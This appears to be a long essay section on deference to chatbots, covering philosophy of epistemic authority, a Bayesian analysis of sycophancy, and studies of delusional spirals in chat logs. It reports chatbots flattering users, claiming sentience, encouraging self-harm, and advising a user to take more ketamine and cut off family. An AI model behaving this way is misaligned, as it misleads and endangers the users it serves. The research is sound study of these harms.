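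These figures also depend on the chatbot being as accurate on Nora's question as it is on average, which is unlikely if she is asking about her sister's motives.

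## How a chatbot takes the place of other sources of knowledge and judgement

When Nora's aunt told her she had been unfair, Nora asked the chatbot whether her aunt was right. Her aunt's opinion no longer settled the matter for her, because she now relied on the chatbot to assess it. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether her aunt or the chatbot deserves more to be believed about the quarrel. Philosophers have a fairly well-developed account of what makes a source deserve to be believed.

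### When it makes sense to defer

The account began in political philosophy, where Joseph Raz asked when a government's orders bind the people who receive them. According to his "normal justification thesis", an authority is legitimate if people would act better on the reasons they already have by obeying it than by working things out for themselves. Its orders then replace their own deliberation, as when a driver stops at a red light without judging whether the junction is clear.

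Linda Zagzebski applied this to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). In her view, an authority's belief gives a person a reason that "replaces my other reasons" rather than just adding to them. She calls this preemption. In a review of the book, also titled *Epistemic Authority*, Baril explains what justifies preemption. The person must conscientiously judge that believing the authority is more likely to give her a belief that survives her own reflection than working the matter out alone. This is close to saying that deferring gets her nearer the truth, but she has to make the judgement with whatever evidence she has.

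Ordinary trust involves something like preemption. Keren points out in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* that parents who install cameras throughout the house as a precaution do not trust their babysitter. Similarly, someone who rechecks everything an adviser tells her does not trust the adviser.

The usual argument for preemption is based on track records. Suppose Nora gets 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, an adviser gets 90% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, they disagree on 42. The adviser is right in 36 of these and Nora in 6. If she always sides with the adviser, she scores 90, but if she follows her own view in half of the disagreements, she scores only 75.

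*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that discarding one's own reasons has problematic results. If Nora is 60% sure of an answer and an adviser who is right 90% of the time independently agrees, she should become about 93% sure, because two sources now support the same answer. If the adviser's word simply replaced her reasons, she would be only 90% sure.

That difference wouldn't change her answer, but in other cases it would. Suppose she is 95% sure of something because she saw it happen, and the adviser disagrees. If she weighs both views, she should still be 68% sure that she is right, but under preemption, she should side with the adviser. A defender of preemption could reply that people are poor judges of when they are entitled to be 95% sure. That worry is reasonable, since most of Nora's doubts about a very accurate chatbot would be mistaken. But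 she also knows a good deal about her family, from seeing it herself, that the chatbot does not.

### Whether a chatbot can be an authority

Zagzebski thinks that even a thermometer or a satellite navigation system can be an authority in a basic sense. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some AI systems qualify too. They outperform human experts at certain tasks, such as reading some medical scans, and the gap in knowledge between system and user resembles that between expert and layperson. Users often can't follow the system's reasoning, but patients often can't follow their doctor's either. Some philosophers think an authority must have beliefs, but Lange replies that if AI systems already do an authority's job, that is a reason to drop the requirement.

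This argument works best for narrow systems that researchers have tested on one task. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) compares AI with a calculator, which is a legitimate authority because people understand well enough what it can and cannot do. Nora doesn't understand her chatbot that well, and it answers questions about tax, grief and her sister in the same assured tone. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) goes further and argues that high accuracy cannot give an AI system genuine expertise.

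Another objection is that a chatbot can't take responsibility for what it tells people. An article in The Conversation illustrates this with a friend who promises to water your tulips but lets them die. You might rightly feel betrayed by the friend, whereas you could only be disappointed if a sprinkler failed to come on. Telling someone something is more like making that promise, because the speaker takes responsibility for its truth.

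Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, develop this into an argument, using the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion:

1. To assert something is to act, and the speaker becomes responsible for justifying the claim.
2. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. So their outputs justify a belief only if some person accepts responsibility for them.

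Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, conclude that language models cannot assert anything. They argue that to assert something, a speaker must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and must be open to sanction by the people it deals with. Models fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement but fail the second.

The last step in Sparrow and Flenady's argument is the weakest. Tree rings are good evidence of a dry summer, although nobody takes responsibility for them. A chatbot's answer could be evidence in the same way if it reliably matched the facts. But Sparrow and Flenady do identify something Nora gives up, which is advice from people who have to answer for it. A lawyer who invents a law may lose her licence, and Nora's aunt will have to face both sisters at the next family dinner. These consequences encourage them to be careful, which gives Nora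 some reason to believe them.

Lange also thinks that opacity makes the standard objections to preemption more serious for AI. A human authority may overlook something the other person knows, but an AI system's impressive record can lead users to assume it has already taken everything into account. If a doctor replaces her own diagnosis with a system's unexplained one, she no longer has any medical reasons for what she believes. Human experts also hesitate and contradict themselves, which helps others notice when something is wrong. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, considers how people judge more familiar sources and finds that chatbots present a new difficulty.

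Many chatbots now display reasoning steps before they answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that these displays encourage people to see the system as human-like and intellectually superior, and to defer to it.

Lange's own proposal is that people should treat an AI authority's output as one weighty reason among others. They should defer by default, but reconsider in four situations:

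- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable authority disagrees.
- The user knows something relevant that the system probably did not consider.

Nora's quarrel fits the first, second and fourth, and it fits the third if her aunt counts as comparably reliable. So the rule would have protected her, but only if she had noticed the bias, and people tend to see a chatbot that agrees with them as unbiased.

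### What an echo is worth

The track-record argument assumes that an adviser's answer does not depend on what the person asking already believes. Sycophancy breaks this assumption.

Take Nora at 60% again, with an adviser who is right 90% of the time and who agrees with her. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she is right is:

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 93%

Now suppose that half of the adviser's answers merely echo her, while the other half are as good as before. If she is right, the adviser agrees whenever it echoes her and in 90% of the other cases, which makes 95% overall. If she is wrong, it agrees whenever it echoes her and in 10% of the other cases, or 55% overall. The chance that she is right is then:

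0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55) = 72%

If Nora does not know about the echoes, she will be 93% sure when she should be 72% sure. The table shows how the result changes with the share of echoes.

| Share of answers that echo Nora | How often the adviser agrees | Chance she is right when it agrees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 93% |
| 10% | 62% | 88% |
| 25% | 69% | 81% |
| 50% | 79% | 72% |
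| 90% | 96% | 62% |

Even a small share of echoed answers matters, because echoing adds agreement mainly where Nora is wrong. Disagreement stays just as informative, since an echo never disagrees. Whatever the share of echoes, when the adviser contradicts Nora, there is only a 14% chance that she is right. But an adviser who echoes her half the time contradicts her on 21 questions out of 100, compared with 42 for an honest one.

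Echoes also make the adviser's track record misleading. A tester who asks questions without revealing an opinion finds that the adviser is right 90% of the time. When Nora asks the same questions and reveals her opinion, it is right 75% of the time. It is right only 45% of the time on the questions she gets wrong, which are the ones where she most needs help.

Nobody knows how much of a given chatbot's agreement merely echoes the user, and the share surely varies by subject. Since users sway the best current models less on facts than on advice, Nora should discount the chatbot's agreement about her sister's motives much more than its agreement about a date.

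On Keren's account of authority, a government can create a new reason, as when it orders everyone to drive on the left, but an epistemic authority can only pass on good reasons that it already has. If the chatbot agrees with Nora because she has told it what she thinks, its agreement gives her no reasons beyond her own.

Zagzebski also requires that a person who believes something on authority would have had reason to believe the opposite if the authority had believed the opposite. A chatbot that echoes its user reverses this relationship, because its answer depends on the user's view. If Nora's sister typed in her own account of the sale, the same chatbot might well give an answer in her favour.

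### Whose place chatbots are taking

*Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, contrasts chatbots with search engines, which list competing sources and leave the user to compare them. A chatbot combines sources into one answer, so the user may leave it to the system to decide which ones deserve trust. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "epistemia" for situations in which plausible language replaces the evaluation of evidence. The term fits a chatbot less well if it links to its sources, although the links help only people who open them.

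Programmers provide some of the clearest evidence that people have moved from one source to another. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) reports that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. The drop doesn't show whether programmers now get worse answers, but other experts can correct a public answer and usually don't see a private chat.

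The evidence is less clear in medicine. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health, and that about seven in ten of these conversations took place outside normal clinic hours. A count of conversations can't show how many of these people would otherwise have waited for a doctor, searched the web or done nothing.

Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, analysed how willing 30,994 people in 35 countries were to let AI act as a companion, mental health adviser, doctor or teacher of children. People were most often willing to accept it as a companion. This suggests that AI may compete more with friends than with doctors, although willingness in a survey is weaker evidence than behaviour. The American survey in which a third of teenagers had chosen an AI companion over a person for a serious conversation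 suggests the same.

Conversation may help a chatbot acquire roles that nobody formally gave it. *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models* (Ferrario, Termine and Facchini) compares this to the case of a popular entomology teacher whose school assigns him a course on the history of music. He knows little about the subject, but he is confident, plays the clarinet and answers vaguely enough to sound informed. His students come to treat him as an expert, partly because of how they themselves respond to him. Nora's chatbot may have become her family counsellor in much the same way, after months of giving her useful answers about other things.

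Chatbots can also influence moral judgements without the user noticing. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) gave 767 Americans a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. Participants first read ChatGPT's advice, which argued for the sacrifice in some cases and against it in others. Their judgements moved towards the advice even when they knew it came from a chatbot, yet 80% said they would have reached the same judgement without it. The experiment tested a single artificial dilemma, so it shows that a chatbot can influence a judgement, but not that users come to treat it as a lasting authority. Records of ordinary conversations provide some evidence of more complete deference.

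Deferring on moral questions may have a drawback even when the advice is good. Baril suggests that understanding the reasons for one's moral and religious beliefs is an important part of living well, and that some people may therefore do best to work these beliefs out for themselves. If Nora apologises only because a chatbot told her to, she has done the right thing without understanding what her sister resented, and may upset her in the same way again. The same objection applies to an aunt who only issues verdicts, whereas a good adviser, whether chatbot or aunt, would help Nora see the reasons.

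### How academics and scientists use AI as a source

Experts are changing how they treat AI too. Yang and Ma, in *Towards a typology of epistemic relationships in human–AI interaction* (2026), interviewed 31 academics about research and teaching, and identified five relationships:

- Epistemic abstention, or keeping AI out of the work of knowing.
- Instrumental reliance, or using AI as a tool.
- Contingent delegation, or handing over some tasks under certain conditions.
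- Co-agency collaboration, or developing knowledge together with AI.
- Authority displacement, or letting AI take over standing that a human source had.

These relationships vary with the context, so the same academic might let AI tidy a bibliography but refuse to let it interpret an interview. Asking whether someone defers to AI therefore makes little sense without specifying the task. Interviews with 31 people can't show how common each relationship is, but they show that displacement is only one of several outcomes, even among people who rely heavily on knowledge.

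Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, consider AI's effect on a whole field. They identify four roles that scientists imagine for AI: searching and summarising the literature, standing in for human participants or other sources of data, analysing datasets too large for people to handle, and judging the merit of other scientists' work. They argue that AI appeals to scientists in each role because it seems to overcome human limits, and that this makes three illusions more likely.

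Messeri and Crockett conclude that AI could lead scientists to produce more research while understanding less. Researchers may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do because a model predicts it well. They may think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. They may also think an AI system has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and its developers' choices. If a whole field adopts the same tools, fewer people will work in ways that could expose the shared mistakes.

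This argument about risks is supported by research on how people think, not by measurements of AI's effect on science. Some of AI's contributions are easy to check. A proof that passes a computer checker is correct whatever illusions people have about it, though a mathematician who can't follow it may learn little from it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that critical review by humans could become obsolete if AI agents come to pursue and publish knowledge without sustained human input.

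### Whether people lose the skill to check

Someone who lets a chatbot do a task may get worse at the task, and so worse at judging the chatbot's work. *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) is often cited as evidence of this. Among 666 people in the United Kingdom, those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking and reported handing over more of their thinking to technology.

The study measured everyone only once, so people who were already weaker critical thinkers may just have used AI more. Younger participants also used AI more and scored lower on critical thinking, so age could explain some of the link.

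In the endoscopy study that Shaw and Nave cited, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI assistance. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. They may have come to depend on the system to highlight suspicious areas. But the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to use AI, so changes in patients or workload could also have contributed to the decline.

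The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave some students an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot while they practised mathematics. Those students did 48% better on the practice problems than students without it, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. They did even better in practice, and the harm on the exam largely disappeared.

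These studies make it likely that people learn less when a chatbot supplies the answers, and plausible that experts lose some skill. None of them directly tested whether people became worse at catching a chatbot's mistakes. Checking an answer can take less skill than producing it, as when a student substitutes a solution back into an equation, but checking a reading of a scan takes nearly the same skill as reading it. Nora's case is closer to the scan, because to check the chatbot's account of her sister, she has to imagine the sale from her sister's side. She gets less practice at that if she stops talking to people who know them both.

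### When the alternative is worse

The human authorities that chatbots replace are not always good. Nora has a frank aunt, but someone else's relatives may be controlling, misinformed or unwilling to discuss the problem, and a lawyer may cost more than the car. By Raz's test, someone in that position would be right to defer to a chatbot on any question where it did better than they could with the help they have. A chatbot may also offer a way out of a community whose trusted authorities are unreliable.

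In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) use the philosophy of authority to criticise those who want to protect users. They argue that regulators, companies and clinicians treat people with close relationships to AI as confused, without first justifying why they should overrule what those people report. When users explained why they valued GPT-4o, for example, commentators treated their explanations as symptoms of dependency. Bye and Kuhlmann think this is worst for neurodivergent people and others whose ways of relating differ from the norm. They write that for many of these people, the alternative to AI is "silence" rather than human connection.

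Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, likewise point out that people who lose access to a supportive chatbot do not gain a human confidant as a result. They also describe the opposite danger, in which decisions "migrate to the system" or the system shapes users' decisions without their realising.

Bye and Kuhlmann are right that people have special authority about their own experience. Nora knows better than any regulator whether the chats comfort her. But she has no special authority on whether the chatbot is right about the law or how often it repeats her opinions back to her. It is possible to respect what users report and also tell them how a chatbot behaves when they state an opinion.

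There is good evidence that a capable AI adviser can correct beliefs that the people around someone have failed to change. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans talk to GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. The researchers instructed the model to argue against the theory, and it responded to each person's own evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later.

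## How the four harms reinforce one another

Nora's chatbot, unlike the one that talked people out of conspiracy theories, has no instructions to argue with her. By the third week, each harm may be making the others worse. She trusts the chatbot partly because it agrees with her, she talks less to the aunt who might object, and she takes any remaining doubts to the chatbot too.

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the harms could reinforce one another. "Folie à deux" is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. A user states a belief, the chatbot validates it, and the user comes back with a firmer version. That version then shapes the chatbot's next reply, because the chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far. The same loop can strengthen the user's sense that the chatbot is a friend,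 which encourages longer chats and less contact with other people.

To illustrate the loop, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played an employee who suspected colleagues of deliberately leaving them out of lunch, and another played the chatbot. The more paranoid one side's message was, the more paranoid the other side's next message tended to be. This is weak evidence about people, because a language model played both parts and the researchers had told each copy what sort of character to play. Two of the psychiatrists involved had seen similar patterns in patients at UK clinics, but the researchers describe many aspects of their proposal as speculative.

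### Five links

The full loop has at least five links, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Link | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement raises trust | Experiment | Extra flattery may add little trust |
| Trust gives agreement more weight | Correlation | Experiments have not isolated trust |
| Attachment reduces outside contact | Correlation | In a trial, people saw others as much as before |
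| Less contact leaves fewer people to disagree | Argument only | The missing people might have agreed too |
| Approval feeds back into training | Experiment, for each half separately | Companies disclose little about how they use approval |

Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a chatbot more when it approved of their conduct than when it condemned it. Much of that gap may exist because disagreement lowers trust. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective chatbot as less respectful than an ordinary one or either of two sycophantic ones. The ordinary chatbot did not differ significantly from the sycophantic ones on respect, satisfaction or trust. Making a chatbot franker might therefore lose a company some trust, while making it more flattering would gain little.

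The evidence on the second link is mostly correlational. People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took more of its advice, and people who trusted AI more followed more of its mistakes. Experiments have tested the link only indirectly, by varying how confident a chatbot sounds. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that answers given with medium or high confidence shifted people's beliefs more than hesitant ones, and that hesitant answers made people more likely to move away from the AI's position. But sounding confident is only one way a chatbot can gain trust, and a more trusted chatbot is not always more persuasive. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the chatbots, although they respected one of them less.

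The most useful evidence for the third link comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who randomly assigned people to a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people expected it to take slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough. Over three weeks, the sycophantic group's satisfaction with their real social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They still preferred to take personal problems to people close to them, but by a smaller margin.

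Yet the sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did. The neutral group felt better understood by people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13 points. Nora might ring her aunt as often as before but enjoy it less. Three weeks may be too short for that to change her habits, and the experiment varied how much the chatbot agreed with users, not how attached they were to it. The evidence that attached users see less of other people comes from surveys, and their isolation could have come before the attachment.

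The fourth link, that someone who sees fewer people hears fewer objections, seems almost true by definition, but it matters only if the people they no longer see would have objected. Some friends make a problem worse. For example, adolescent friends who repeatedly validate each other's negative thoughts, which psychologists call co-rumination, become more anxious.

The fifth link works over months and through other users. If Nora gives a reply a thumbs-up, the chatbot she is using doesn't change, but her rating may help to train the next version. Experiments have found that people rate approving replies more highly, and that selecting replies with a reward model that favours agreement makes a chatbot more sycophantic. The GPT-4o update is the best-known case in which a company may have made its chatbot more sycophantic by training it on its own users' ratings.

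### How a rational user could spiral

The first step of the loop, in which agreement strengthens a belief, could do serious damage even without attachment or isolation. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) show this in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, using a mathematical model of a user who wants to know whether vaccines are safe. In the model, vaccines are safe, and the user starts out giving that a 50% probability. Each round has four steps.

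1. The user states an opinion, in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two facts. If vaccines are safe, each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards safety. If they are dangerous, the chance is 2/5.
3. The chatbot tells her one thing. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply makes whatever claim best supports the opinion she has just stated, whether or not it is true.
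4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the reply was impartial. The next round starts from her new belief.

A fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards danger if vaccines are dangerous and a 2/5 chance if they are safe. Hearing a fact that points towards danger multiplies the odds of danger by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5, and hearing one that points towards safety divides them by 1.5. So if she has heard n more facts for danger than for safety, her odds of danger are 1.5ⁿ to 1. With four more, she is 84% sure that vaccines are dangerous. With eight more, she is 96% sure, and with twelve more, her odds are about 130 to 1, or just over 99%.

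She would rarely get that far with an impartial chatbot, because most of the facts are evidence against danger. A sycophantic chatbot just supports whatever she said last, without aiming to convince her of anything. Each fact it gives her as evidence of danger makes her more likely to say "dangerous" in the next round, and so more likely to hear another.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven levels of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This was very rare with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it happened in half of the conversations when every reply was. At that extreme, the replies carry no information about vaccines, so the user's early statements determine which belief she ends up with. A chatbot that made random claims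 regardless of the user's beliefs also misled some users, but fewer at every level.

### Why true facts and warnings don't fully work

One possible remedy is to stop the chatbot from saying anything false, but it can still choose which truth to tell. Suppose it has two facts about vaccines, each with an independent 60% chance of pointing towards safety and otherwise pointing towards danger, and it always tells the user one that supports her view if it can. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, she hears a fact for danger unless both facts point towards safety, so she hears one 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). When she says that they are safe, she hears a fact for danger only if both facts point that way, which happens 16% of the time (0.4²).

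An undecided user expresses each view half the time, so she hears facts that suggest danger 40% of the time, as often as she would from an impartial chatbot. At first, her belief therefore tends to move towards the truth. But if an unlucky run of facts makes her more than about 71% sure of danger, she starts to hear more facts that suggest danger than safety, and her belief in danger tends to grow. With these settings and no limit on the number of rounds, about 15% of users would eventually become 99% sure of the false claim that there is danger, compared with 0.8% of those with an impartial chatbot, even though every fact they heard was true.

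The other remedy is to warn the user. A warned user in the model knows how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies, but she has to estimate from the conversation how often its replies are sycophantic, while also working out whether vaccines are safe. The warning makes spirals much rarer, but they remain significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies are sycophantic. In that range, she can't dismiss every agreeable reply, because many of them are honest. Above it, the flattery becomes obvious and she stops learning from the chatbot. Combining the two remedies doesn't end the problem either, because carefully selected true facts are harder to detect as flattery than invented ones.

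The remaining risk to a warned user is small, however. Someone who reasons perfectly and understands how the chatbot works can wrongly become 99% sure in only about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. An impartial chatbot already produces almost that many errors. Chandra and colleagues accept that the increases can be small but argue that they matter when a billion people use chatbots. That is a fair point about public health, but such small increases also mean that a well-understood warning removes most of the danger in the model.

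Real warnings would probably do less, because few users understand a chatbot's behaviour as precisely as the warned user does. The model also leaves out a good deal:

- The user has no source of information except the chatbot. She can't ask an aunt, read a newspaper or notice that her vaccinated friends are well.
- The question has two possible answers, and she knows exactly how strongly each fact counts.
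- She never gets bored, changes the subject or stops.
- She feels nothing for the chatbot, and her trust in it grows only through what she infers.

Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist spiraling, but a stubborn person who ignores what chatbots say would never spiral, despite reasoning worse than the ideal user. They also suggest that 50% to 70% of current chatbots' replies are sycophantic. That range comes from SycEval, which tests whether models give way when challenged and is a poor guide to how often a chatbot picks convenient facts. Their model shows that people can spiral without being irrational, but its percentages don't predict how many people will.

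### Torres, Brooks and other delusional users

Eugene Torres, an accountant, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. He had no history of mental illness, according to the New York Times reporting that Chandra and colleagues cite. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Allan Brooks, another user, became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

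Both men came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, yet both kept spiralling. This fits the finding that warning users does not fully prevent spiralling, though the warned user in the model knows much better what to look for than either man did. Torres also lost contact with the people most likely to contradict him, a step the model omits. Ketamine can itself disturb a person's sense of reality, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from the conversations alone.

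Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on such cases in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They obtained chat records, many through a support group, from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The records held 391,562 messages. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o. They used a language model to label each message for 28 behaviours, and its labels matched the majority label from human raters on 77.9% of a sample.

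More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic (the paper also gives the figure as more than 80%). In 37.5%, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had great significance, and in 21.2%, the chatbots implied that they were sentient. Every user treated the chatbot as sentient and, at some point, expressed romantic interest in it.

Several of the harms appeared close together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Moore and colleagues leave both possibilities open: romance may have kept people talking, or people who were going to talk for hours may have been more likely to become romantic.

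These 19 people were not typical users. The researchers excluded records without signs of delusion, so the study can't show how often flattery or romance leads to one. But chatbots sometimes behaved dangerously once a delusion was under way. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

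Long conversations seem to make such failures more likely. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave newer models 589 excerpts from these records and scored their replies. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Each extra 100 messages also raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and relationship-building by about six, even after the researchers controlled for the chatbot's earlier behaviour in the conversation. Attachment could therefore worsen the other harms simply because attached users have longer conversations.

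The newer models still showed these behaviours, but less often than the originals. GPT-5.4 behaved delusionally in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 86.2% of the original ones. This comparison overstates the improvement because the researchers had picked the excerpts for their bad replies. When GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals, answered the same messages again, it behaved delusionally in only 50.3% of its replies.

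### Ordinary conversations

Few people have chats like these. Sharma and colleagues measured how often milder and more severe forms occur in their 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another graded the rest from none to severe on three kinds of potential distortion.

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate | Severe |
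|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot validates a questionable belief | It confirms a delusion or supplies invented information |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks it to decide right and wrong | The user hands over moral judgement as a whole |
| Actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions across different parts of life |

Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300), and the other two severe forms were rarer. Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of use.

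Nora's chats belong to the riskiest topic and fit its most common pattern. When a conversation distorted reality, it was most often about what another person thought or felt, and the chatbot usually did this by validating the user's belief, less often by inventing something. Some replies confidently called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", although the chatbot had heard only one side.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, a user had apparently adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, a user had acted against their own values. Typically, they had sent a message the chatbot drafted and then expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

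Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, these signs of actual harm were more common when the user was more attached to the chatbot or treated it as more of an authority. These two risk factors had stronger associations with harm than the other two in the study, dependency and vulnerability. This is the best evidence from everyday use that the harms occur together, but it probably overstates the connection. The same model graded attachment and harm from the same transcript, so an emotional conversation could score highly on both. And the researchers could detect harm only if the user came back and mentioned it, which attached users are more likely to do.

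Most conversations that distorted the user's view of reality escalated, as the user built on each confirmation from the AI. Those that distorted value judgements mostly stayed steady, with users asking for one verdict after another on the same situation. At least within a single conversation, a feedback loop therefore better describes how false beliefs grow than how people come to defer on moral questions.

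In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Users can't mark a chatbot down for a false belief they still hold. Ratings fell below average only when there were signs of actual harm to the user's value judgements or actions, often because the user had expressed regret.

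Training on such ratings would be bad, but training on preferences does not have to make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit these behaviours from a chatbot, generated 32 replies to each, and selected replies with a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection barely changed the rate of harmful replies, so the preference model did not prevent them, but it did not favour them as users did.

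The study's percentages are rough. The grading model came within one level of human graders more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" as a match for "severe". Because severe cases are rare, even a few false alarms matter. If the grader had wrongly marked one in every 4,000 harmless conversations as severe, a third of the cases of severe reality distortion would be mistakes. The study is just as likely to have undercounted harm, because the screening missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations and much harm never appears in a chat. It also examined each conversation in isolation, so it could not show whether attachment came before or after the harm. It covered only Claude, whose users and behaviour may differ from those of other chatbots.

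### Whether the illness or the belief came first

All of this could be true without chatbots causing delusions. People who are becoming ill may talk to a chatbot for hours because they are ill, and might have developed the same delusions without it. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out that people with psychosis have worked new technologies into their delusions for over a century, but people don't take this as evidence that radio, for example, causes psychosis.

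In some cases, the illness clearly came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He began to spend most evenings alone with an AI only after doctors had diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed medication. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose mania had an obvious cause, drug use.

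But a chatbot can make an illness worse without having started it. In Shah and Morrin's case, the chatbot appeared to support the man's delusions and contradict medical advice, which could delay recovery whatever had caused the episode. The comparison with radio is also limited, because a broadcast does not change in response to what a listener believes about it. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) argue in *Characterizing the spiral* that a chatbot can help to build a delusion because it mirrors the user's language, produces endless personal material and validates what the user says.

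*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) offers a different reply, which is that people with AI-associated delusions tend to be older than people usually are when a primary psychotic illness begins. This suggests that not all of them were about to fall ill anyway. The evidence is weak because drugs and mania can cause delusions later in life, and because the ages in published cases depend partly on who uses chatbots heavily and whose case attracts attention. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that such reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

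The best attempt to separate the two explanations is a statistical analysis of the 19 delusional users' records. If users were the only source of the delusions, a chatbot's messages should not help predict what the user writes next, once the user's own earlier messages are taken into account. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, found that they do (p < 0.001). They then estimated, for each of four paths, how much a delusional message raised the chance of a later one.

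| Path of influence | Average increase in log-odds | Messages until half the influence has faded |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's messages on its own later ones | 1.09 | 2.5 |
| User's messages on their own later ones | 0.39 | 2.4 |
| Chatbot's messages on the user's | 0.38 | 0.8 |
| User's messages on the chatbot's | 0.24 | 0.5 |

An increase of 1.09 roughly triples the odds that the next message is delusional, and an increase of 0.38 raises them by nearly half. On average, then, the chatbot's messages influenced users' later messages about as much as the users' own earlier messages did. A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies did the most to sustain the delusion. Those replies are part of the text it continues, so once it has endorsed a delusion, it tends to keep doing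 so even without further encouragement from the user. The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model has no such memory, so real spirals may be harder to escape than simulated ones.

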